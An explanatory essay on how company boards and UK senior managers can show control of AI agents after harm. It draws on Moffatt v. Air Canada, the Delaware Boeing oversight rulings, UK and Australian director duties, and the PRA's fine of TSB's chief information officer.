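# Board accountability for AI agents: showing control after harm

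## What it means to show control of an AI agent that has caused harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A bank might use one to update customer records or start a payment, and a software company might use one to write and release code. An adverse outcome is harm to a customer, a third party or the company itself that an agent's action contributed to. After an adverse outcome, the company's directors and senior managers may have to show a court, a regulator or an auditor that they were in control of the agent.

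Control in this sense requires both knowing about a risk and having the power to act on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) draws on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor in arguing that an organisation can coherently answer for something only if it has both. A manager who could have halted an agent but had no idea what it was doing wasn't in control of it, nor was one who watched it go wrong on a dashboard but had no way to stop it.

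### Why an agent is harder to answer for than ordinary software

Ordinary business software follows steps that a programmer wrote down. If it pays the wrong supplier, an engineer can usually find the rule that sent the money there. An AI agent, by contrast, is given a goal by its user and works out how to reach it. An agent told to clear a backlog of refund claims might read the customers' emails, query the order database, call on another agent to check the photographs, and then pay. Nobody wrote that sequence, and the next claim may produce a different one. Asking the agent for its reasons is little help because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will produce a plausible explanation that need not match what led to the action.

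Companies already answer for employees, who also decide how to carry out their tasks, but Reed and colleagues reject the comparison with AI agents. An agent can mistake correlation for cause in ways a person wouldn't, and it may have a tolerance for risk that differs from the company's and is hard to detect. Employees can be baffling too, so the bigger difference may be scale. A clerk who misreads the refund policy gets some claims wrong until a colleague notices, but an agent that misreads it the same way can affect every customer it deals with that night.

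Speed makes this worse. Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, warns in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026) that an agent may make thousands of small decisions over time, and that customers may lose out before they notice. Agents also work unaided for longer than they used to. The research group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person. Mills cites its estimates that leading models could finish tasks of roughly 4 minutes about half the time in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours by February 2026. A reviewer who looks only at the end of a 12-hour task has the equivalent of a day and a half of a person's work to check at once.

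Many companies rent the model inside their agent from a supplier and have no say over when it changes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal runs on another firm's model. The supplier upgrades the model, and the pattern of the fund's returns shifts. No alert goes off, because no single component has broken. Even a model that stays the same can get worse at its job as products, fraud patterns and customers change, which engineers call model drift. In either case, the company's good test results may no longer reflect how its agent performs.

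### The board, the senior manager, the deployer and the developer

The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its business. The developer builds and supplies the AI model or the agent. Usage varies. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", while Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for an intermediate firm that adapts the model, and call the company that runs it the "user". One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI laboratory runs its own agent on its own systems.

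The developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how a particular bank will use it, while the bank knows how it will use the model but may never hear about the failures. Some of this ignorance comes from commercial secrecy, and some was unavoidable because the risk appears only when one firm's technology is combined with another's. Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain has complete information. They would keep the regulated company primarily responsible but have regulators take account of what the others contributed. Mills says that firms currently remain responsible for outcomes even when they rely on someone else's model.

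The deployer's board oversees the business, and its managers run it. Directors decide how much risk the company will take, ask for reports and respond to warnings, but they don't operate the agent. A senior manager is a named executive who is personally accountable for an area of the business. In UK finance, the term means someone approved under the Senior Managers Regime. If a refund agent pays out too much, the board may have to explain how it expected to hear about such problems, and the head of customer operations may have to explain why the agent was able to pay that amount.

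### Liability, personal duty and control

After a harmful outcome, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether the company must pay, whether a named person failed in a duty, and whether anyone was in control of the agent.

The best-known ruling on whether the company must pay is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, though the page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, but didn't get it.

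Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

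It's a small case. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. The chatbot also wasn't fully an agent, since it gave information but took no action. But lawyers and regulators elsewhere have reached much the same view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement in 2026 on how English law treats harm from AI. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that an AI has no legal personhood and so cannot be liable. Ordinary contract and negligence law mostly settles who pays. The statement doesn't bind judges, though the firm expects them to find it persuasive. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case with higher stakes, in which the tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from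 minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator dismissed the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate.

*Moffatt* contains very little about control. Rivers didn't need to know who at Air Canada looked after the chatbot, who had tested it or whether anyone read its answers, and the airline offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers found that the airline took no reasonable care because the chatbot's answer was wrong and the airline didn't explain why a customer should have trusted one part of its website over another. The finding didn't depend on how the airline controlled the chatbot. Missing evidence also weakened the airline's case on other points. It relied on contract terms without producing them, and it gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not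 have helped it.

Whether a named person failed in a duty depends on that person's own conduct. In Delaware, shareholders can bring a Caremark claim, which alleges that directors or officers failed in bad faith to set up or heed a system of oversight. In UK finance, the regulator asks whether a senior manager took reasonable steps to prevent a breach, judged by what could fairly be expected of someone in that position. A company can owe money even when no individual has failed in a duty. Under English law, an organisation cannot delegate some of its duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The Taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI caused the kind of harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital had not been negligent in allowing the AI's use.

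Whether anyone was in control is a question of fact that depends on what limits the agent had at the time, who could see what it was doing, and who could have stopped it. A regulator could identify the person accountable for the agent and still find that nobody was able to steer it. Where agents act on their own within set limits, Mills expects accountability under the Senior Managers Regime to stay clear while "meaningful human control" becomes hard to show.

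### What an outcome proves about control

Harm alone is weak evidence that a company has lost control of its AI agent. Suppose a company lets an agent pay refunds of up to £200. Its tests found that about one payment in a thousand was wrong. Management accepted that rate, a clerk checks a sample every day, and the company can halt the agent within minutes. At 10,000 refunds a month, it should expect about ten wrong payments. These are real errors, and the company may owe people money for them, but they fall within limits that people chose, monitored and could enforce. A wrong payment of £20,000 would be different because it would mean that the cap had failed.

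If the company had no cap, no daily check and no means of halting the agent, but the error rate was still 1 in 1,000, the chance that the first 500 refunds would all go through correctly would be 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. So a company with no controls would more likely than not be able to show its board 500 refunds without an error.

A clean record is also evidence of control only if someone was monitoring the agent. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation can reward companies for monitoring less, because close monitoring produces evidence of fault and a duty to intervene, while light monitoring lets them plead ignorance. In *Moffatt*, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. This admission came nearly three months after the conversation and three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of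 it.

### Five levels of autonomy

How hard it is to show control depends on how much the company has handed over to the agent. Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels by the role left to the human, using a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The examples here all come from a financial firm's risk and compliance department.

| Level | Human's role | Who does what | Example from Mills |
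|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's identity file |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI work together | An investigator and AI jointly build a money-laundering case file |
| 3 | Consultant | AI leads, the human guides | AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate; people set the appetite for risk |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares, the human authorises | AI investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report; an analyst approves the filing |
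| 5 | Observer | AI acts within boundaries, the human monitors | AI adapts its detection strategies and pursues investigations; people watch for drift |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day and do little damage. This matters for accountability because it means the company chose the agent's level of autonomy, or let its supplier choose it. A court or regulator can ask who made that choice and why.

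Mills describes level 3 in two ways that give the human quite different amounts of control. In some places the AI recommends and the human decides, and in others the AI leads while the human gives guidance. Feng and colleagues mean the latter, with the agent planning and carrying out the work and the user possibly having no means of taking over directly. A company that places an agent at level 3 should say which version it means.

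The label can also overstate how much control a person has. At level 4 a person authorises the key steps, but Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. An analyst who approves four hundred filings a day is labelled an Approver but works much more like an Observer. Mills therefore thinks it will not be enough to say that a person remains "in the loop". The firm has to be clear about what the person is there to do, what information they get, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge.

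### What executives report

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (October 2026) reports a Censuswide survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eighty per cent said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those, 40% reported a change to AI governance policy or framework in response. Almost all, 98%, had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet when asked who was responsible for adverse outcomes from AI agents, only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer.

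IBM sells governance tools and consulting, so it gains if companies find these numbers alarming. Executives also reported the numbers themselves, and nobody audited them. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, adds that escalating an incident doesn't show that the company dealt with it well, and that a company that didn't change its policy may still have retrained staff or changed its software. Agents didn't cause all the incidents. IBM also counted data exposures, security breaches and faulty AI-driven decisions, and only 35% of respondents said they were running agents in production. More than half of those reporting an escalated incident must therefore work at companies that weren't running agents in production.

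The 17% figure shows that companies differ over which role should answer for an agent. IBM presents this as a gap in accountability, but each company could still have a clear answer of its own. A retailer might sensibly pick its head of operations, and a bank its chief risk officer. To find a real gap, one would have to ask several people at the same company who answers for a given agent and check whether they give the same name.

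The executives' views on legal liability are more worrying. When an AI system causes significant harm, 14% said the supplier should be liable, and 20% said the deployer and supplier should share liability in proportion. These are views about what the law should be, but a company that plans around them may be disappointed. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not have foreseen.

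## What courts ask of directors after a corporate disaster

When an AI agent's mistake costs a company a lot of money, the company may have a claim against its directors for failing to oversee the agent. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the board normally decides whether to bring such a claim. Directors seldom sue themselves, so shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if they first persuade a judge that the board couldn't decide impartially. They usually try to show that most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

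Many oversight cases end at this early stage or settle soon after it. The judge assumes the shareholders' specific allegations are true and reads them alongside company records the shareholders obtained before suing. The resulting rulings show what evidence can allow a claim to proceed, but they don't establish what the directors did.

### The Delaware duty of oversight

Directors' duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). The judge, William Allen, called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders bringing a Caremark claim can allege either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. The usual example of failing to monitor is ignoring a red flag, a warning that reached the directors and called for a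 response.

In either case the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they weren't doing their job. The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as akin to recklessness, is not enough. Directors who believed they were reasonably performing their duties did not act in bad faith, even if they performed them badly. Delaware directors also owe a duty of care, but state law lets companies excuse them from paying damages for breaching it, and most large companies do.

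Zurn also separates business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to take, but they may not let the company knowingly break the law. According to a 2022 ruling she cites, no Delaware court had yet imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk.

Judges look more closely at risks that are central to the business. The leading opinion is Leo Strine's for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Ice cream made by Blue Bell had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, 2019). The court held that a board must at least try to put in place a reasonable system for monitoring a central risk such as food safety. Blue Bell's managers had regularly briefed the board on operations, and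 the company had nominally complied with food regulations, but the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) notes that neither fact was enough to protect the directors. The court wanted evidence that the board itself had a way of hearing about food safety.

In the *McDonald's* case (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, for the part of the company they run. By that reasoning, a technology chief who runs a company's AI agents could face a claim for consciously ignoring warnings about them. Enforcing the duty is harder. In both of the Boeing cases below, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue the officers.

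Judges allowed several Caremark claims to proceed in the two years after *Marchand*. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that since 2023 the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against several companies' directors but allowed others that gave detailed evidence of ignored red flags. A claim over Teligent, a drugmaker that went bankrupt in 2021, survived a motion to dismiss in September 2025.

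### Boeing before and after

Boeing's directors have faced Caremark claims over two disasters. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS, which Boeing had added to keep the nose from rising too far, had repeatedly pushed it down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the claim over the crashes to go ahead. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Zurn dismissed the claim over that accident on 13 August 2026.

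In 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn compared Boeing's board against a list of failings from *Marchand*, but stressed that the list wasn't a set of rules for every company. The list also shows what had changed between the two cases.

| Failing in *Marchand* | Before the 737 MAX crashes | Before the door-plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| No board committee for safety | No committee had airplane safety in its charter | A committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
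| No duty on managers to report | The chief executive told the board what he chose to | Managers filed regular reports on risks, incidents and repairs, and aimed to report serious incidents within 24 hours |
| No regular discussion | The board often met without mentioning safety | Safety came up at every board meeting |
| Warnings stopped at management | Employees' complaints about the 737 MAX never reached the board | Directors heard about defective parts, false records and alleged retaliation against inspectors |
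| The board heard only good news | Managers assured the board that the plane was safe | Managers admitted that some of their fixes weren't working |

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before writing to the board. In a half-page email, he called the fleet safe and didn't mention the MCAS software. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots. A director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, who told the board that the article was false. The directors first met on 23 November, in an optional call for which no minutes exist. In December they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February they put off any investigation until the regulators had finished. A second 737 MAX crashed less than a month later.

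The directors had not been told how serious the danger was. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed MCAS, and Boeing had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Zurn nevertheless found that the crash and the press reports were themselves red flags, which the directors could notice without any internal system.

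The shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence favourable to the directors that was missing from these documents did not exist, so missing minutes could hurt the directors as much as embarrassing ones. The directors' emails also counted against them. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that another company where he had worked began every board meeting with product safety. The lead director, David Calhoun, had meanwhile given newspapers a false account of how quickly the board had acted. Zurn took all this, including Collins's push for better oversight, as evidence that directors had known their oversight fell short.

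The case settled, with Boeing receiving $237.5 million and agreeing to a long list of reforms, including most of those in the table's right-hand column.

### Why the door-plug warnings weren't enough

The door plug came off at 15,000 feet because four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had removed them to repair rivets on a fuselage made by the supplier Spirit AeroSystems and hadn't put them back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the finished work. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The board's safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and it sent members to inspect the factory on 18 January.

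Since Boeing now had a reporting system, the shareholders argued that the directors had ignored what it told them. They filled 95 pages with alleged red flags from board papers. Zurn rejected them on several grounds:

- Reports about an inexperienced workforce, late parts and repeated repairs described business risks, which the directors were entitled to manage as they judged best.
- The board knew that the FAA had sent Boeing formal notices, but the shareholders didn't show that it knew those notices concerned missing records of removed parts.
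- Warnings about lost tools, debris left in aircraft and retaliation against inspectors had no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts.
- Workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, a problem Boeing called "stamping" noncompliance, but the reports also showed managers investigating the causes and retraining staff.

The stamping reports are the hardest to dismiss. In 2023 managers told the board that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. In Zurn's view, management was "iteratively addressing" an ongoing risk, and there was no clear need for the board to step in. The documents that helped the directors therefore contained plenty of bad news, along with a diagnosis and a plan. Debevoise likewise advises boards to record who owns each problem and how the company is responding.

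The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. The records weakened this argument too, because they showed that Boeing delayed its targets when defects or regulators' orders got in the way.

Zurn was deciding whether the shareholders had shown that the directors acted in bad faith, not whether Boeing had its factories under control. An FAA audit after the blowout alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and federal accident investigators described "systemic" problems, but directors can make an honest effort while the company loses control. They may also have to answer for what they told investors. A federal court in Virginia refused to dismiss separate claims that Boeing had misled its shareholders about safety oversight.

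### Applying the test to an AI agent

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. In June, the lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) still based their predictions in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* on how judges had treated other risks. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI does not change the legal standard but does change how directors prove their good faith.

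The 737 MAX case may be the best guide so far, because it concerned software that acted without waiting for a person. The software, MCAS, wasn't AI, but Boeing's safety analysis relied on people to intervene, much as many companies plan to do with agents. The analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds and found that a delay of more than ten could be catastrophic. A board that relies on staff to catch an agent's mistakes could ask whether anyone has measured how long staff take to catch them.

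Whether judges apply the stricter scrutiny from *Marchand* will probably depend on what the agent does. They are unlikely to apply it when the agent drafts advertisements. Matera expects AI to become critical when a company relies on it to meet its legal obligations, as banks do when they use it to detect money laundering.

Suppose a bank's agent reviews money-laundering alerts and closes the ones it judges harmless. The board learns that the agent wrongly closes 2% of them, and that a named manager has found the cause and is fixing it. After the second Boeing ruling, shareholders would struggle to call that a red flag. If the board instead learned that the agent had been clearing payments to sanctioned customers for two months, and that nobody was stopping it, the directors would have a clear warning of illegal conduct. A report that the agent writes rude emails wouldn't support a claim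 over losses from the sanctions violations, because the two problems are unrelated.

The agent might also be the system meant to produce the warnings. As Matera points out, directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never appears, so an agent that misses suspicious payments might protect them from a claim. But he thinks they could still be liable for ignoring signs that the monitoring had failed. If the bank's alerts fell by half while regulators' enquiries and customers' complaints rose, the board should have someone test the agent, even though the drop in alerts might look like good news on a dashboard.

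A dashboard that nobody questions may count as a reporting system, depending on what it shows and whether the board asked for it. Boeing's directors received a monthly business summary and competitor dashboard before and after the first 737 MAX crash, but it didn't help them in court. It focused on production and sales, CEO Dennis Muilenburg chose its contents, and the board had never asked for safety information. A bank's dashboard that shows only how many alerts an AI agent closed and how much money it saved would have the same weakness. If the board had ordered a dashboard that reported wrongly closed alerts and unresolved failures, shareholders would find it much harder to claim that no system existed. They could still fault the directors for doing nothing if the dashboard showed something alarming.

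In the door-plug case, the board papers showed managers looking for the causes of problems and trying to fix them. That may be harder with an agent. Bongiorno and colleagues warn that the opacity of AI systems makes it harder to diagnose an incident, and therefore to give a court or regulator a credible account of the remedy. A board paper may honestly report that the root cause is unknown, but directors would want it to include the limits the company has put on the agent in the meantime.

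### Is the bad-faith standard too lenient?

Before the 2026 ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the shareholders' argument for stiffer liability when a company commits misconduct, reforms itself and then fails again. The court didn't adopt that argument. Debevoise reads the ruling to mean that a second safety failure doesn't lower the bar for proving bad faith, at least when the underlying problem is different. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) say the ruling may narrow the Caremark doctrine.

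A critic might worry about this because of the stamping reports. If a board can watch a problem persist for two years and avoid liability because managers keep trying to fix it, a company could produce plans indefinitely without fixing anything. Vague reporting can also protect directors. The FAA notices might have become a red flag if someone had told the board what they were about.

Defenders of the current rule reply that a stricter one would punish boards for asking questions. Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and directors who feared that might prefer to be told less. Judges also know the outcome when they assess a decision, which makes a reasonable risk look foolish. The law firm Wachtell Lipton argues in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the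 law should expect directors to make a good-faith effort, not to be infallible.

Much of the published comment comes from firms that advise companies. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), who stress the deference that Delaware courts give directors, are partners at the firm that represented Boeing's directors. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract Delaware companies by arguing that Delaware isn't friendly enough to directors. That competition gives Delaware a reason to avoid frightening directors, though it doesn't make the ruling wrong.

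The defenders are right that boards need room to receive bad news. Their argument is weaker when a board keeps hearing about the same problem, because it can then ask for a deadline and independent tests of the fix. Delaware law may not punish directors who don't ask. But if an agent repeats an error thousands of times a day, two years of unsuccessful fixes would be poor evidence of control, even if the directors acted in good faith.

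### Where carelessness can be enough

Directors in the UK and Australia can breach their duties without acting in bad faith. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience expected of someone in their role. If a director knows more than that, the standard rises to match. A former software engineer on a bank's board might therefore have to spot problems in a report on AI agents that other directors could reasonably miss, but a director's ignorance of AI doesn't lower the standard.

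English judges also expect directors to supervise work that they delegate. The best-known example is *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of Barings Bank caused by one employee, Nick Leeson, trading without authorisation. The court held that directors may delegate tasks but must still know enough about the business to supervise them. Leeson's managers had failed to look properly into how he was making such large profits. Directors should likewise look into how an AI agent achieved any remarkable savings it reports.

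UK directors have a wider duty than Delaware directors, but it doesn't lead to frequent lawsuits against them. They owe the duty to the company, and a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf needs the court's permission. In finance, regulators can also act directly against executives under the Senior Managers Regime.

A public regulator plays a larger part in Australia. Section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person with the same position and responsibilities. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can ask a court to fine those who don't, or to ban them from managing companies. The Act protects honest and informed business judgments, but this protection doesn't cover a director who never considered the question.

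In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that wrongly classified about 1.5 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had also missed the error, but the judge, John Middleton, found that the directors had breached section 180 because they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it. He did not accept the volume of board papers as an excuse, since a board can control what information it receives. ASIC did not have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties, as shareholders would in a Caremark claim.

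ASIC used section 180 again in December 2022, when it sued eleven former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over their handling of money-laundering risks. Two of the executives admitted breaches, and in 2025 the Federal Court fined them and temporarily banned them from managing companies.

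## What the UK asks of a named senior manager

UK financial regulators can fine an executive personally for careless oversight, without having to show bad faith. They do this under the Senior Managers Regime, which Parliament created after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold anyone at the top of a failed bank responsible. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and covered nearly all regulated financial firms by the end of 2019. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. The FCA supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

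### Approved roles and personal duties

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to certain roles, such as chief executive, finance director or head of risk. The firm submits a Statement of Responsibilities with each application, setting out which parts of the business the person will answer for. If a bank's AI agent mishandled complaints, an investigator would probably start with these statements.

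None of the roles covers AI by name. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that both regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee they saw no need for a dedicated AI role. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to fall on the Chief Operations function (SMF24), whose holder normally runs the technology. Many smaller firms have no SMF24, so the chief executive may have to answer for the agent.

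The regulators can pursue a senior manager in two ways. The first is through the conduct rules, which set personal standards. Staff at every level must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and must be open with regulators. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, they must also "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, make sure it follows the regulators' rules, and delegate only to appropriate people whom they then supervise. They must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

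An AI agent isn't a person, so a manager would struggle to argue that handing work to an agent satisfies the delegation rule. It's safer for the manager to treat the agent as part of the business they must control, and to appoint someone to supervise it.

The second way is the statutory duty of responsibility, for which the regulator has to prove three things:

- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
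- The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

A 2013 law would have put the burden of proof on senior managers, presuming them responsible for a breach in their area unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. Critics thought this unfair, and in 2016 Parliament replaced the presumption with the present duty. A manager who disputes a regulator's decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh.

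The regulator's burden of proof gives a manager only limited protection. Regulators can demand the firm's documents and interview its staff. If they find that an agent had been rejecting valid insurance claims for months, and nothing shows that the responsible manager ever asked about its error rate, they have some evidence that the manager didn't ask. The manager would then want emails, meeting notes or witnesses to rebut it.

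### How the FCA judges reasonable steps

Under its Handbook, the FCA compares what the manager did with what a competent manager would have done at the time, in the same role and circumstances. The Handbook lists many considerations, and the FCA can take others into account. The table gives the main ones from the Handbook, with examples for a bank that uses AI agents.

| What the FCA considers | What it might mean for an AI agent |
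|---|---|
| Whether the manager considered the available information carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion | Reading the test results, including the failures, before approving the launch |
| The nature, scale and complexity of the business | Checking an agent that handles mortgage arrears more closely than one that books meeting rooms |
| What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns | Acting on the FCA's published warnings about AI |
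| Whether the manager delegated to a capable person and supervised the work | Giving the agent's supervisor enough time to check it, and asking what they found |
| Whether the manager corroborated and challenged what others reported | Comparing the supplier's error rate with the bank's own sample |
| Whether the manager sought independent expert advice where appropriate | Having an engineer from outside the project test the agent |
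| Whether the manager dealt with suspected problems promptly | Lowering the agent's payment limit while engineers look for the cause |

These considerations don't require a manager to explain how a language model works. A manager who isn't an expert can rely on people who are, but has to get an adequate explanation from them and keep a reasonable understanding of the work. For an AI agent, that understanding would probably include what it can do without approval, how often it gets things wrong and how quickly the firm can stop it.

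### Why the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer

The closest precedent so far is a bank's failed move to a new IT system. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, a British bank whose systems still ran on technology belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. TSB planned to move its customers to a new platform, which Sabadell's IT company, Sabis, would build and run. Sabis relied on 85 other companies to deliver the service, though it had little experience of managing large numbers of UK subcontractors.

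TSB had hoped to move its customers in November 2017 but postponed the migration when the work fell behind. It went ahead over a weekend in April 2018. The data moved across successfully, but the platform began to fail almost at once. The failures disrupted branches, telephone banking, the website and the mobile app, and affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The bank didn't return to normal until December.

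A review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May found a serious gap in the testing. The platform was to run from two data centres, but the tests of its performance under load had covered only one.

TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the FCA and PRA together fined it £48.65 million for failing to manage the migration and its suppliers properly.

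Carlos Abarca had been TSB's chief information officer and held the SMF24 role. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. It found he had broken the conduct rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their part of the business complies with regulation. TSB had outsourced the platform to Sabis but remained responsible for managing the resulting risks.

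Shortly before the migration, Sabis confirmed to Abarca in writing that it was ready. That confirmation relied partly on assurances from Sabis's own suppliers. Some of these described what the suppliers expected or intended to do, not work they had completed. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't done enough to establish what the confirmation was based on. He also hadn't made sure that TSB formally reassessed Sabis's ability to do the job as work went on, even after the delay had shown that the project was in trouble.

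### Relying on an AI supplier

The PRA expected Abarca to find out whether the assurances he had received were good enough to rely on. It didn't expect him to build the platform or inspect every subcontractor's work. A manager who buys an AI agent could be in much the same position, because the company selling it may have built it on another company's model and may know only what that model's developer has published.

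Suppose a supplier tells a bank that its complaints agent is "99.5% accurate and ready for deployment". The bank handles 40,000 complaints a month, so even if the figure is right, it should expect about 200 wrong decisions. The manager would need to know whether those were spelling mistakes or refusals to compensate people who had lost their savings. They would also need to know whether the supplier had tested the version the bank was buying, connected to the bank's databases and with the same power to make payments. A promise that the next version will fix a known fault is a statement of intention, like some of the assurances behind Sabis's letter.

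The manager might need to repeat the assessment later. TSB's delay was a reason to reassess Sabis, just as a new model or wider permissions would be a reason to reassess an agent.

The precedent has limits. Sabis belonged to the same group as TSB and had built the platform for it, so Abarca was well placed to demand answers. A small lender that rents a model from a large AI laboratory may get nothing beyond published documents. It could still test the agent on its own cases, restrict what the agent can do, or decide not to buy it. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's view of what he should have done.

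Parliament has given regulators powers to oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. But Addleshaw Goddard noted in its briefing on AI that the Treasury had yet to designate any. Mills stresses that firms remain responsible for managing the risk that a supplier fails, even with these powers in place.

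### Where the regime comes under strain

The Mills review drew on 140 written submissions. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, but firms wanted to know what it would require of them as they automated more work. The review assessed how well the regime would work at each of the five levels of autonomy.

| Level and human role | The review's assessment of the Senior Managers Regime |
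|---|---|
| 1, Operator | Works effectively, because people directly oversee the tasks |
| 2, Collaborator | Works effectively |
| 3, Consultant | Works effectively, but people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| 4, Approver | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes more complex |
| 5, Observer | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and meaningful human control is likely to be hard to evidence |

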